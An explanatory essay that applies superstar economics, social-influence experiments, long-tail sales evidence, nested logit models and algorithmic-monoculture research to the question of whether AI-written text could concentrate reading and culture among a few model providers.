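# AI as the best available author in every genre: superstar economics and the concentration of culture

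## What is a superstar effect, and what counts as cultural concentration?

In economics, a superstar effect is a pattern in which small differences in quality or fame turn into large differences in audience and income. The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the idea its standard form in his 1981 paper "The Economics of Superstars", whose examples include comedians, classical musicians and economists. In each of these fields, a few people earn very large incomes while those just behind them earn far less, even though most customers could barely tell the two groups apart. Writing fits the pattern because an author writes a novel once, and each further copy costs little, whether ten people read the book or ten million.

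Suppose language models, the AI systems that produce text, come to write the best available text in every genre. Only a few companies train the leading models. Would readers then mostly read what those models write, and would culture come to follow those companies' tastes?

Cultural concentration can mean three things, and each can occur without the others. *Concentration of sales* means a few titles or bylines account for most purchases or reading time. *Concentration of source* means a few AI models or companies produce much of the text, whatever name is on it. *Concentration of content* means texts become more alike in ideas, plots or style.

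Imagine an online shop with 10,000 novels under 10,000 different bylines, each of which sells exactly 100 copies. Sales are perfectly even, but if one AI model drafted every novel, concentration of source is total, and the shop's sales records would not show it. Only comparing the novels would show whether content is concentrated too, since the model might have written 10,000 quite different books, or the same book 10,000 times with the names changed. Content can also become concentrated when source is not. After a hit about vampires, thousands of human authors may each write a vampire romance, so that the books grow alike although no two have the same author.

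Each kind of concentration therefore needs its own evidence. Sales figures show where readers' money goes. Measuring concentration of source requires knowing which model, if any, wrote each text. For concentration of content, researchers need the texts themselves. They often convert each text into a list of numbers and calculate how close the lists are to each other, a score called embedding similarity.

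### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The provider, meaning the company that trains the model and offers it for use, starts with an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the word that really came next in the collection gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. Given the first line of a story, it can continue in any style found in the collection, good or bad. To produce text, software draws one word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This is called sampling, and it is why the same request can produce a different story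 each time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the provider trains the model to imitate example texts or answers. In preference training, a person or another AI model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs. Another method first trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings, and then applies reinforcement learning. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more probable. When an answer can be checked, as in mathematics, an automatic test can replace the reward model. No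 such test exists for a short story, so the scores have to come from somebody's taste or a model's imitation of it. The provider then serves the same finished model to all its users, who may number in the hundreds of millions.

### Rosen's model of superstars

Rosen's explanation of superstars relies on two conditions, which Clement (2002) describes in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*. The first is imperfect substitution, meaning that lesser talent is a poor replacement for greater talent. An evening with several mediocre singers does not add up to an evening with a great one. The second is joint consumption, meaning that many people can enjoy the same performance at once. A recording or a printed book lets a single performer or author serve a whole market. Before the phonograph, people might never hear a better singer than the best one in their town, but recordings let them listen to Enrico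 Caruso.

The mathematics starts with the reader. A reader gets through *n* books, each of quality *z*, and the benefit is the product *nz*. Each book costs its price, *p(z)*, plus a fixed amount *s* for the time it takes to read. That time cost is the same for a good book as for a bad one, and most of the model's force comes from it. The full cost of one unit of quality is therefore

(*p(z)* + *s*) / *z*.

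If one book offered quality more cheaply than another by this measure, every reader would switch to it. So for books of different quality to sell side by side, the ratio has to be the same for all of them. Call this common value *v*. Rearranging gives the price of a book of any quality:

*p(z)* = *vz* − *s*.

If *v* is 1 dollar and the reader's time, *s*, is worth 10 dollars a book, a book of quality 20 sells for 10 dollars and a book of quality 22 sells for 12. The second book is 10 percent better, but its price is 20 percent higher. Counting time, the reader gives up 20 dollars for the first book and 22 for the second, in line with quality. Time makes up 10 dollars of each total, so the whole 2-dollar difference is in the price. The effect is larger when the reader's time is worth more; with *s* at 15, the two prices are 5 and 7 dollars, a gap of 40 percent. At the original values, a book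 of quality 10 has a price of zero, and anything worse is not worth reading even for free.

So far, each extra unit of quality adds the same dollar amount to the price. Income is convex, meaning that it rises more steeply towards the top, because the audience grows as well. An author who can charge more per copy gains by selling more copies, up to the point where reaching one more reader costs as much as the copy brings in. Suppose that reaching the next reader costs one cent for every reader already reached. An author who sells at 10 dollars then stops at 1,000 readers, and one who sells at 12 dollars stops at 1,200.

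| Quality | Price | Readers | Revenue | Revenue after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 22 | $12 | 1,200 | $14,400 | $7,200 |
| 24 | $14 | 1,400 | $19,600 | $9,800 |

Raising quality by 10 percent raises revenue by 44 percent, and raising it by 20 percent nearly doubles revenue. In general, one more unit of quality adds *v* dollars per copy sold, so it is worth *v* times the audience, which also grows with quality. Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and superstars* that total earnings in Rosen's model rise at an increasing rate with talent because more talented people produce more, and that this would hold even without imperfect substitution.

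When copying is free and no audience is too large, the best author can serve every reader. Suppose two authors have quality 22 and 20, and the reader's time is worth 10 dollars as before. The weaker author will cut the price to zero if necessary, and the reader then spends 50 cents' worth of time per unit of quality. The stronger author can charge at most 1 dollar and still match that. All ten million readers in the market pay that dollar, so the stronger author earns 10 million dollars and the weaker one, who is 9 percent worse, earns nothing.

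If a third author has quality 22, the price falls to zero, and the star keeps an audience but earns nothing. The economist Moshe Adler, whose rival theory comes next, develops this point in a handbook chapter, *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005). He argues that in Rosen's theory a star among equals is poor, while an artist far better than the rest may prefer to charge a high price to a few people. Someone both hugely popular and hugely rich must be better than the others "just by the right amount".

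Adler also reports an objection from Lex Borghans and Loek Groot, who doubt that cheap copying raises the star's income. Suppose two consumers would each pay 2 dollars to hear artist B and 1 dollar to hear artist A. Without copying, each artist plays to one consumer, and B earns 2 dollars. With free copying, B can win both consumers, but A's threat to undercut holds the price to 1 dollar, so B still earns 2 dollars. That result depends on having one artist for every consumer. With a thousand consumers and the same two artists, B's income rises from 2 dollars to 1,000. But even in the two-consumer example, B gains the whole audience without earning more. A writer or an AI provider can likewise take over a market's reading time without making much money from it.

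The superstar effect does not require monopoly power either. According to Clement, Michele Boldrin and David Levine derive it under perfect competition. In their theory, better copying technology at first raises everyone's pay at the same rate, because it widens the market. As the technology improves further, it crowds out the less able performers until the best one holds the entire market. Early gains for all authors from a new technology would therefore be weak evidence of how the market will end up.

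The largest gap in Rosen's account is taste. He defined his market narrowly, as one service offered at different qualities, which leaves out differences between kinds of work. Schulze (2003) notes in *Superstars* that the model would lead us to expect two or three film stars of each sex, when there are far more. People disagree about what is good, and even those who agree get tired of the same thing, which limits how much of the market the best performer can take. Both limits matter a great deal for AI, because one model can write in more than one style, and can even write a different text for each reader.

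### Adler's alternative: stars among equals

In 1985, Adler argued that many artists have enough talent for stardom, and that stars exist because people want to consume the same art as others. He assumes that enjoyment grows with knowledge, so somebody who has read six of an author's novels gets more from the seventh than a newcomer would. Economists call this stock of knowledge consumption capital. According to Adler, people build it by exposure to the work, by talking about it with others and by reading about it in the press. The last two are much easier when the artist is popular, since a reader who picks an obscure novelist has few people to discuss the books with.

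The process can start without any difference in talent. Consumers at first choose at random among equally good artists. By chance, one artist ends up with a few more followers, which makes that artist slightly more rewarding to follow. Others then switch, which widens the lead and attracts still more followers. In practice, artists also improve their chances by appearing on talk shows or buying copies of their own books to get onto the bestseller list.

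Adler's theory differs from Rosen's in two ways. First, a newcomer as good as the star cannot win the audience by charging less, because a lower price does not make up for the lack of fellow fans. Under Rosen's assumptions, the same newcomer could easily enter the market. Second, fans who sample an unknown artist have years of familiarity with the star and none with the newcomer, so they conclude that the newcomer is worse. For Adler, a fair comparison of talent would have to hold that familiarity constant, because otherwise the ranking by success produces a ranking of "pseudo-talent in its own image".

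The two theories therefore differ about what would happen if an AI model wrote better novels than any person. If Rosen is right, higher quality and a low price are enough to make readers switch. If Adler is right, readers may stay with authors their friends also read, even if the AI's novels are better, until enough other people have switched. That would slow the change at first and speed it up later.

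Early studies of market data did not settle which theory was right. William Hamlen studied 115 singers who recorded between 1955 and 1987, using the harmonic richness of the voice as his measure of talent. Singers with better voices sold more records, but sales rose less than in proportion to voice quality, the opposite of what Rosen expected. Schulze replies that a rich voice is hardly what makes a pop singer good, and cites Bob Dylan. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox counted gold records from 1958 to 1989. The counts fit a pattern in which half of the performers with any gold record have exactly one, a sixth have two and a twelfth have three. A simple process that ignores talent generates this pattern. Each buyer picks a record with a probability proportional to its previous sales, and occasionally picks one that nobody has bought. But Schulze notes that buyers who looked for quality, had somewhat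 different tastes and liked some variety could have produced the same counts.

The Queen Elisabeth piano competition comes closer to a clean test because its organisers draw the playing order by lot. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that this order affects who does well, and that those who do well go on to better careers. Adler reads this as support for his view, arguing that audiences learn from the prize whom everyone else will be listening to. The finding shows at least that a random advantage can last, but not whether audiences wanted to hear the pianists others were hearing or simply trusted the jury.

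### An experiment with eight parallel markets

Because history runs only once, nobody can check from market data whether a hit would have been a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same market several times. They set up a website with 48 songs by bands that almost nobody knew and recruited 14,341 participants, most of them through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them from one to five stars, and download the ones they liked.

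A fifth of the visitors, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their choices gave the researchers a measure of each song's quality, meaning how much this population liked it without knowing what others had picked. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and about 1,400 in the independent group. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, each world listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

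Inequality rose in all sixteen worlds. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has them all. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports that in the first run the coefficient was 0.25 among people who chose independently and averaged 0.35 in the worlds with download counts. In the second run, the corresponding values were 0.20 and 0.51.

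The winners also differed from world to world. With 48 songs, the average share of downloads is about 2 percent. In the second run, a song's share differed between two worlds by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 points between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues conclude that Rosen's explanation is incomplete, since part of the steep rise from quality to success came from people responding to each other's choices.

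The increase from 0.35 to 0.51 has more than one possible cause. The second run made popularity easier to see, but it also put popular songs where people click first. The participants differed too. In the first run 36 percent were female, compared with 74 percent in the second, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this affected the findings much. Comparing people with and without the counts within the same run avoids this difference in participants.

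Krumme and colleagues reanalyzed the data, splitting each choice into whether to try a song and whether to download it after hearing it. Download counts and screen position changed which songs people tried, but not what they thought of a song once they had heard it. The typical participant listened to only one song, so a song that few people tried had little chance of becoming a hit, however good it was.

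Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether bad luck can last. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, they inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the favourites. Over time the false ranking became true for most songs, but the very best songs recovered. van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that recovery is the normal outcome and that most experiments stop too early to show it.

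Van de Rijt argues that an inferior option keeps its lead only if the share of people who choose it next is at least as large as the share who have chosen it so far. For example, 95 percent of the first arrivals might pick an option that only 15 percent of people would pick on their own. If the next group is the same size and gives equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, 55 percent of them will choose it. Its overall share then drops to 75 percent, which weakens the signal for the following group, and the share keeps falling. Van de Rijt reanalysed six sets of experiments, including the music market, and found that the better options gained ground in each. He then ran a new experiment with longer chains of choices, and the better option ended up ahead in every trial.

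These results weaken the case that luck alone keeps stars in place, but they do not test Adler's mechanism. In the situations van de Rijt studied, an unpopular option is as easy to find as a popular one and loses no value for being unpopular. Adler argues that unpopular work is less valuable because there is nobody to talk to about it. A real bookshop, unlike a page with 48 songs, also puts most of its stock where few people will look.

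### Television and the incomes of entertainers

None of this tests Rosen's main prediction that income will shift to the very top as technology enlarges the audience one performer can reach. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021; final version 2023) tests it using the arrival of television in the United States. Before television, a successful entertainer played to a few hundred people at a time. A local station multiplied that audience at least tenfold. Early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so each new station enlarged the market for entertainers in its own area but not for those in areas without a station.

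Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 to compare actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers across 722 local labour markets. A new television station doubled the share of local entertainers in the top 1 percent of all American earners, from 4 to 8 percent. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by an estimated 50 percent, though Koenig cannot rule out that it didn't rise at all. The number of entertainers between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell. Total employment of entertainers dropped by about 13 percent wherever people could receive a television signal.

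Several checks suggest that the stations themselves raised top entertainers' incomes, rather than simply opening in places that were already booming. In 1948 the regulator discovered an error in its model of how signals spread, and stopped issuing licences for four years. Top entertainers' incomes did not rise in towns that had been next in line for a station. In towns that did get one, the incomes of doctors, engineers and managers did not change. The strongest evidence came from the videotape recorder, which from 1956 let studios record a show once and send it everywhere. Local filming declined, and by 1970 the advantage of towns with stations had disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist with a show on a Los Angeles station, won a poll as the local personality who most deserved national fame. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano again and playing at the openings of shopping malls.

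This is strong evidence that larger reach can concentrate income as Rosen described, but weaker evidence that the winners were the most talented. Koenig traced later television stars back to the 1940 census and found that about 60 percent had already been in the top tenth of earners, and fewer than 5 percent in the bottom tenth. Stations mostly hired people who were already successful, which fits Rosen's theory if their success came from talent and Adler's if it came from an existing following.

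In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig said that superstars do not arise where "two mediocre people can achieve just as much as one very good person". That may exclude a good deal of writing. Two passable instruction manuals might serve as well as one excellent manual, for example, although a reader who wants a great novel will not be satisfied with two passable ones.

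### The long tail

Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, gave a more hopeful account of cheap copying in his 2004 article "The Long Tail". A physical shop has to earn back the rent on every shelf, so it stocks what sells, whereas an online shop can list a book that three people a year will want, at almost no cost. A graph of all titles from most to least popular has a tall head and a very long, low tail. Anderson expected online shops to move demand into that tail, since many readers had settled for bestsellers only because they couldn't find anything closer to their taste.

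Under Rosen's formula, the tail has value only because people disagree about quality. If everyone agreed, free distribution would do nothing for an obscure book, since a book that isn't worth the time it takes to read stays unread even when it is free. A history of one narrow-gauge railway may have quality 5 for nearly everybody and quality 40 for a few hundred enthusiasts, whom the online shop can now reach.

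Later evidence supported part of this. In "The Longer Tail" (2010), Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith estimated that niche books made up 36.7 percent of Amazon's book sales in 2008, and that the benefit to readers from such books had grown at least fivefold since 2000. But demand was still concentrated in the most popular titles. In "Should You Invest in the Long Tail?" (2008), Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School found that on the online music service Rhapsody, the top 10 percent of titles accounted for 78 percent of plays and the top 1 percent for 32 percent. She and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had also found that in American home video sales from 2000 to 2005, the number of titles that sold only a few copies a week nearly doubled, while the number that sold none quadrupled. Among the successful titles, a shrinking group accounted for most of the sales.

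These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors asked how much readers buy that an ordinary bookshop would not carry. Elberse asked what share of sales goes to the top tenth of a catalogue, which depends on the catalogue's size. If a catalogue has 1,000 books that sell ten copies each, the top tenth has a tenth of the sales. If it then gains 9,000 books that nobody buys, the top tenth is the original 1,000 books and has all of the sales, even though readers are buying the same books as before. Anyone measuring concentration in a market filling up with machine-written titles will have the same problem.

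Anderson could also assume that a longer tail meant more authors. An AI model that writes a thousand niche titles lengthens the tail of sales but adds only one author.

Tools that help readers find books in the tail can also make sales more concentrated. Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar, in "Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall" (2009), modelled systems that recommend products based on past sales and ratings. They found that such a system can increase the variety of products each person buys while shifting the market's total sales toward fewer products. Suppose that 100 readers each buy a different book, and a recommender then persuades all of them to buy the same second book. Each reader now has two books instead of one, but the recommended title has gone from no sales to half of all copies sold.

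## What changes when the best author is a model that can write for every reader?

A human star leaves most of the market to other people because their time is limited. Suppose the best crime novelist could also write the best romances, at quality 21, while the next-best romance author reaches 20. The novelist finishes only one book a year and writes crime because crime novels pay better. Romance readers therefore get the book of quality 20, and its author makes a living. An AI model with the novelist's abilities would write both, because a second book needs only more computing. Rosen could treat each market as one narrow service, since a performer who takes up one has little time for another. A model that is slightly ahead in many genres can hold the top place in all of them at once.

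Readers have to wait because an author's hours are limited. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes a writer of fanfiction (stories by fans about existing characters) who had published a new instalment every two weeks for years. The writer complained that a devoted reader had been putting each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one without waiting.

Readers' time stays as scarce as before, but once all text is nearly free, a weaker author can no longer compete on price. Quality alone then decides between books of the same length. Books are still imperfect substitutes for one another, whoever wrote them. On Rosen's assumptions, an AI model therefore attracts readers by writing better books, and a flood of weaker machine-written books would attract no one.

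Joint consumption, the other condition in Clement's account, changes the most. Every copy of a printed novel contains the same words, but a model can write a different text for each of a million readers. Those readers share the model, which the provider trained once. If everybody read stories made to order, each title would have only one reader, and sales would no longer be concentrated in a few titles, even if a single provider supplied every story.

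A story with one reader also lacks the shared knowledge of a work that Adler thought made stars. Every's *Power Laws Have More Power Than You Think* (2023), an essay by a former Time Warner strategist, questions whether people benefit much from a large audience for their favourite show. It predicts that hits will persist anyway, because people copy each other's choices, either as evidence of quality or to fit in. Its rule of thumb is that copying matters most when options are hard to compare and a bad choice wastes a lot of time. If this is right, personal texts would replace short, casual reading first and long books would remain a market of hits, since a novel takes many hours to read and a made-to-order story may take five minutes.

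The essay's Netflix figures only partly support this claim. The top tenth of Netflix's original series drew about 95 percent of worldwide demand in 2018 and about 75 percent in 2022, so demand became less concentrated but was still very uneven.

### Who gets paid

If a thousand people use the same model to produce equally good thrillers, anyone who charges more than the others loses the sale, so the price falls towards the cost of producing and advertising a book. Like Rosen's star among equals, they then have readers but almost no income. The model's provider can still charge all of them for using it, as long as no rival offers one as good.

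Prices on Amazon are loosely consistent with this reasoning. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran samples from about 48,000 ebooks through an AI detector. Books with detected AI text cost $7.93 on average, and the others cost $16.53. Part of this gap probably has other causes, because the averages do not adjust for subject or author experience. They also found that inexperienced authors were more likely to use AI.

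Demand can concentrate even when prices are low. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) extends Rosen's theory to digital products that anyone can make. Once attention is the scarce resource, easy entry can lower the average return while a few products take a larger share of demand.

### How much can volume win?

In Rosen's model, readers agree about quality, so weaker books attract none of them. To allow for differences in taste, economists often use a logit model, in which a reader's opinion of a book is the sum of a value that all readers share and a personal part that varies by reader and by book. Each reader picks the book with the highest total. Under the model's assumption about how the personal parts vary, a book with shared value δ attracts readers in proportion to *e*^δ, where *e* is about 2.72. A book with shared value −1 therefore gets 37 percent as many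 readers as a book with shared value 0.

Imagine a niche with 1,000 human-written books of value 0 and 9,000 AI-written books of value −1. The AI books' share of readers is

9,000 × *e*^(−1) / (9,000 × *e*^(−1) + 1,000 × *e*^0) = 3,311 / 4,311 ≈ 77%.

Readers like the typical AI book less, yet most of them choose an AI book, because each reader has 9,000 chances to find one they like. The plain logit model assumes that these chances are independent. But if a reader who dislikes one AI book would dislike the others for the same reasons, most of the extra books won't help that reader find one they like.

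A nested logit model allows for this. It sorts the books into groups and gives each group a number λ between 0 and 1, which falls as the group's books become more alike in readers' eyes. A group attracts readers in proportion to its weight,

*W* = (Σ *e*^(δ/λ))^λ,

where the sum runs over the books in the group. For *N* books of equal value, this simplifies to *W* = *N*^λ × *e*^δ. At λ = 1, the formula gives the plain logit result. As λ approaches 0, the number of books stops mattering, and the whole group attracts no more readers than a single book would.

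| Case | Weight of human books | Weight of AI books | AI share of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit (λ = 1 for both groups) | 1,000 | 3,311 | 77% |
| λ = 0.5 for both groups | 31.6 | 34.9 | 52% |
| λ = 0.5 for human books, 0.2 for AI books | 31.6 | 2.3 | 7% |
| Plain logit, with one AI book of value 7 instead of 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,097 | 52% |

The AI books in the first three rows are equal in number and quality and differ only in how similar they are to one another. As similarity rises, their share falls from 77 percent to 7 percent. Similarity also limits how much share they can gain through volume. At λ = 0.2, doubling the number of AI books raises their weight by just 15 percent, and the AI group would need about 4.7 billion titles to match the human books in the third row.

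Quality has no such limit. Raising the value of every AI book by one unit multiplies the group's weight by 2.72, however alike the books are. In the last row, a single AI book takes half the niche because a reader is about 1,100 times as likely to choose it as any one of the human books. It needs a smaller lead if the human books are more alike. If their λ is 0.5, an AI book of value 3.5 is enough to take half the niche.

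The two routes would look different in sales records. With a million readers, the plain logit model gives each of the 9,000 AI books about 85 readers and each human book about 232. Most readers choose AI books, but no single title stands out. On the other route, the single AI book of value 7 has 523,000 readers and each human book has 477, so sales are also concentrated in one title.

Similarity between books also limits how much readers gain. In a plain logit model, readers' total benefit rises with ln(1 + Σ*e*^δ). Adding the 9,000 AI books raises this measure by 21 percent, but the nested logit version of the measure rises by only 2 percent with the λ values in the third row. Reimers and Waldfogel use a nested logit model of Amazon's ebook market to estimate that AI books raised readers' benefit by about 7 percent in 2025, when more than half of new releases contained AI text.

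All of this depends on λ, which describes how readers react to books rather than the text itself. Two romances with nearly the same plot may seem interchangeable to a casual reader and quite different to a devoted one. Embedding similarity can suggest that λ is low, but we can establish that only from readers' choices.

### Stories for one reader

The calculation assumes that AI books are finished before readers choose among them. When a model takes requests, readers can describe what they want instead of hoping that one of its 9,000 books happens to suit them. In the nested logit model, made-to-order stories could have a λ close to 1 even if the same model's unprompted novels are much alike. In Anderson's long tail, a book about one narrow-gauge railway line needed a few hundred enthusiasts to stay in print, while a personalised story about that line needs only one reader.

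Gupta and colleagues studied what people ask for when they can have any story they like. They used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that the Allen Institute for AI recorded through two free chatbots between April 2023 and May 2024, with users' consent. Of its 573,453 English-language conversations, 34 percent included a request for fiction, defined broadly to include roleplay, erotica and "what if" questions about existing characters. An AI model sorted the conversations, and its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

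Two percent of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of conversations fell from 34 percent to 7.1 percent. Even the lower figure may not hold for ChatGPT users in general, because the chatbots required no account and were hosted on a site for AI developers.

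The requests were often very specific, and the median opening prompt was 103 words long. One user wanted a scene from the video game *Persona 4* in which two characters reveal that they are evil, remain devoted to each other and wear new outfits. About half of the fiction was fanfiction, and more than a quarter was sexually explicit. Fan sites already index niche combinations like these with detailed tags, but someone using a model no longer has to hope that somebody has written the story.

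Many users also wanted the same story again. Over several months, the most prolific one started the same scene thousands of times. It was based on the game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, and in it a schoolgirl unexpectedly goes into labour. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42 percent of requests repeated or nearly repeated an earlier one. For the heaviest 2 percent of these users, the figure was 69 percent. Part of that gap comes from the measure itself, since someone who makes the same request twice scores 50 percent and someone who makes it a hundred times scores 99. The taste for repetition predates AI. Gupta and colleagues cite Karl Berglund's study of audiobook listeners, one of whom played Stieg Larsson's trilogy over and over for more than five hours a day.

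Some of the repetition may reflect dissatisfaction with the results. The *Doki Doki* user often restarted until a reply seemed good enough to build on. But Gupta and colleagues think many users enjoyed the variations themselves. They describe a possible "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs a story and reads it with no one else involved. They worry that such stories could leave people with fewer books in common.

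The amount of fanfiction users request suggests a limit to this. Users who ask for a *Persona 4* scene want a private story about characters many other people know. Adler's fellow fans still matter for the characters and the setting, even if nobody else reads the scene. Personalisation could therefore split the audience for individual texts while strengthening a few fictional worlds, most of which human authors and studios created.

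The data are also old. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which much stronger systems have since replaced. Their replies averaged only 385 words. Because the site offered only these models, the conversations cannot show which provider readers would have chosen, but they do show that some people wanted made-to-order fiction even when it was short and full of clichés.

### What hiring algorithms can teach about culture

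Computer scientists have studied what happens when many people rely on one system, which they call *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) opens with the complaint that more people now enjoy the same songs and films, but it models hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

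Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a better algorithm can leave both firms with worse employees. The invented numbers below show how. Each entry is the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 8.95 | 8.80 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 9.30 | 8.85 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm does better with the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 8.85, although both would have got 8.95 without it. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second, because it has to take the next name on the same flawed list its rival used, when an independent ranking might have found somebody better. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the later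 firm to hire must do better when the earlier one used a less accurate ranking.

Later work suggests that such losses are modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) report that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.

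The loss in the two-firm model mostly disappears for readers, because a novel is just as good for the second reader as for the first, whereas a candidate can take only one job. Writers, however, compete for readers' limited time, so two novelists who get the same plot from the same model have to share the audience for it.

Another concern is that the same people might lose everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the decisions were independent. If two firms each reject half of all applicants independently, a quarter of applicants are expected to be rejected by both. If the firms reject the same half, the share rejected by both is twice that, so the ratio is 2.

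Hedden and Raghavan find this worry less serious in hiring. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as separate ones would, because the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next. In culture, everyone can choose the same person. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor. Similarly, a million readers can all choose the same author, and none of them has to take the runner-up. Exclusion is therefore a more serious concern for culture than for the job market the theory describes. Hedden and Raghavan add that film juries would have a reason to differ, since nobody would watch a second ceremony with the same winners.

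The argument that carries over best is about trying new things. Suppose readers choose between two kinds of novel, each of which pleases a fixed but unknown share of them, and every reader picks the kind with the better record so far. If the better kind happens to disappoint its first few readers, nobody tries it again, so its record never improves. Hedden and Raghavan compared a population that shares one record with a population split into groups that keep separate records, much like the eight worlds of the music experiment. In simulations of 1,000 choices, the pooled results were more likely to identify the better option when there were more groups. They also prove that separate records have this advantage whenever the sequence of choices is long enough. The proof assumes that anybody can pick any option regardless of what others pick, which is true of books but not of job candidates.

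They also give reasons for optimism. Large platforms deliberately show people some uncertain options, and even modest differences in taste lead readers to try things that the crowd ignores. A single system could also pool the information of many separate ones, and in their hiring simulations such a system usually did best. A language model trained on millions of authors may resemble such a system, but pooling opinions works best when they are all estimates of the same thing, such as how good a worker is. If half of readers want gore and the other half can't stand it, a mildly gory novel may please neither. A model that writes the books also determines which options exist, so there is no record of how readers respond to a style it never tries.

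### Rival writers and rival models

Competition gives writers a reason to avoid each other's ideas. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models this with writers who use AI to produce one of several types of content and split the audience if they choose the same type. Suppose two writers can each write a thriller, for an audience worth 3, or a western, for an audience worth 2. If both write thrillers, each gets 1.5 and the westerns audience gets nothing. Either could get 2 by switching to a western, but neither knows what the other is writing. In equilibrium, each writes a thriller with probability 4/5 and a western with probability 1/5.

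The best plan for the market as a whole would be more varied, with probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. It would serve audiences worth 3.8 on average, compared with 3.6 in equilibrium and 3 if both always wrote thrillers. The writers choose thrillers too often because the writer of a second thriller gains half the first one's audience without adding anything for readers. Raghavan proves that more competitors make the equilibrium more varied, and that it always does at least half as well as the best plan.

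This pressure affects only people who lose something by producing the same text as others. Raghavan's example is a teacher who uses AI to write homework problems and has no reason to care whether another school gets the same ones. Someone who asks for a private bedtime story has no reason to care either. Competition may therefore keep published books varied without having any effect on made-to-order fiction, where variety has to come from readers' requests or from the model.

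Similar reasoning applies to competition among models. Raghavan tested it by having six small downloadable models supply answers for Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score more if nobody else gives the same answer. For a player without competitors, Meta's Llama 3.1 was the best choice, giving valid answers 92 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better because it had a wider range of valid answers. In every pairing of the six models, the weaker one kept some users once enough people were playing. In Raghavan's theory, only a model that ranks every possible output correctly can keep the whole market whatever rival it faces.

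Rewording the prompt changed the ranking of answers much less than switching models did. Raghavan tried ten other prompts, including some that asked for answers nobody else would think of. These prompts were all short and general, and Raghavan acknowledges that long, detailed requests like those in WildChat might make more difference.

The largest providers already leave some fiction niches unserved. According to Gupta and colleagues, services such as RedQuill sell custom erotica, often written by smaller, specialised models, because ChatGPT restricted explicit content. Character.AI, where users talk to invented or borrowed characters, has more than 20 million monthly users. A model that is best on average can lose such readers by refusing their requests.

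Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make it even harder for one provider to dominate. Anyone with suitable computers can run them without the original provider's permission for each use, which limits what other providers can charge for text of similar quality. People can also train them further, for example on a genre that no large company considers worth the trouble. If open-weight models were much worse than the best models, they would matter less for novels, because readers are unlikely to accept a clearly worse book to save a few dollars, but they would still matter for writing that only has to be good enough.

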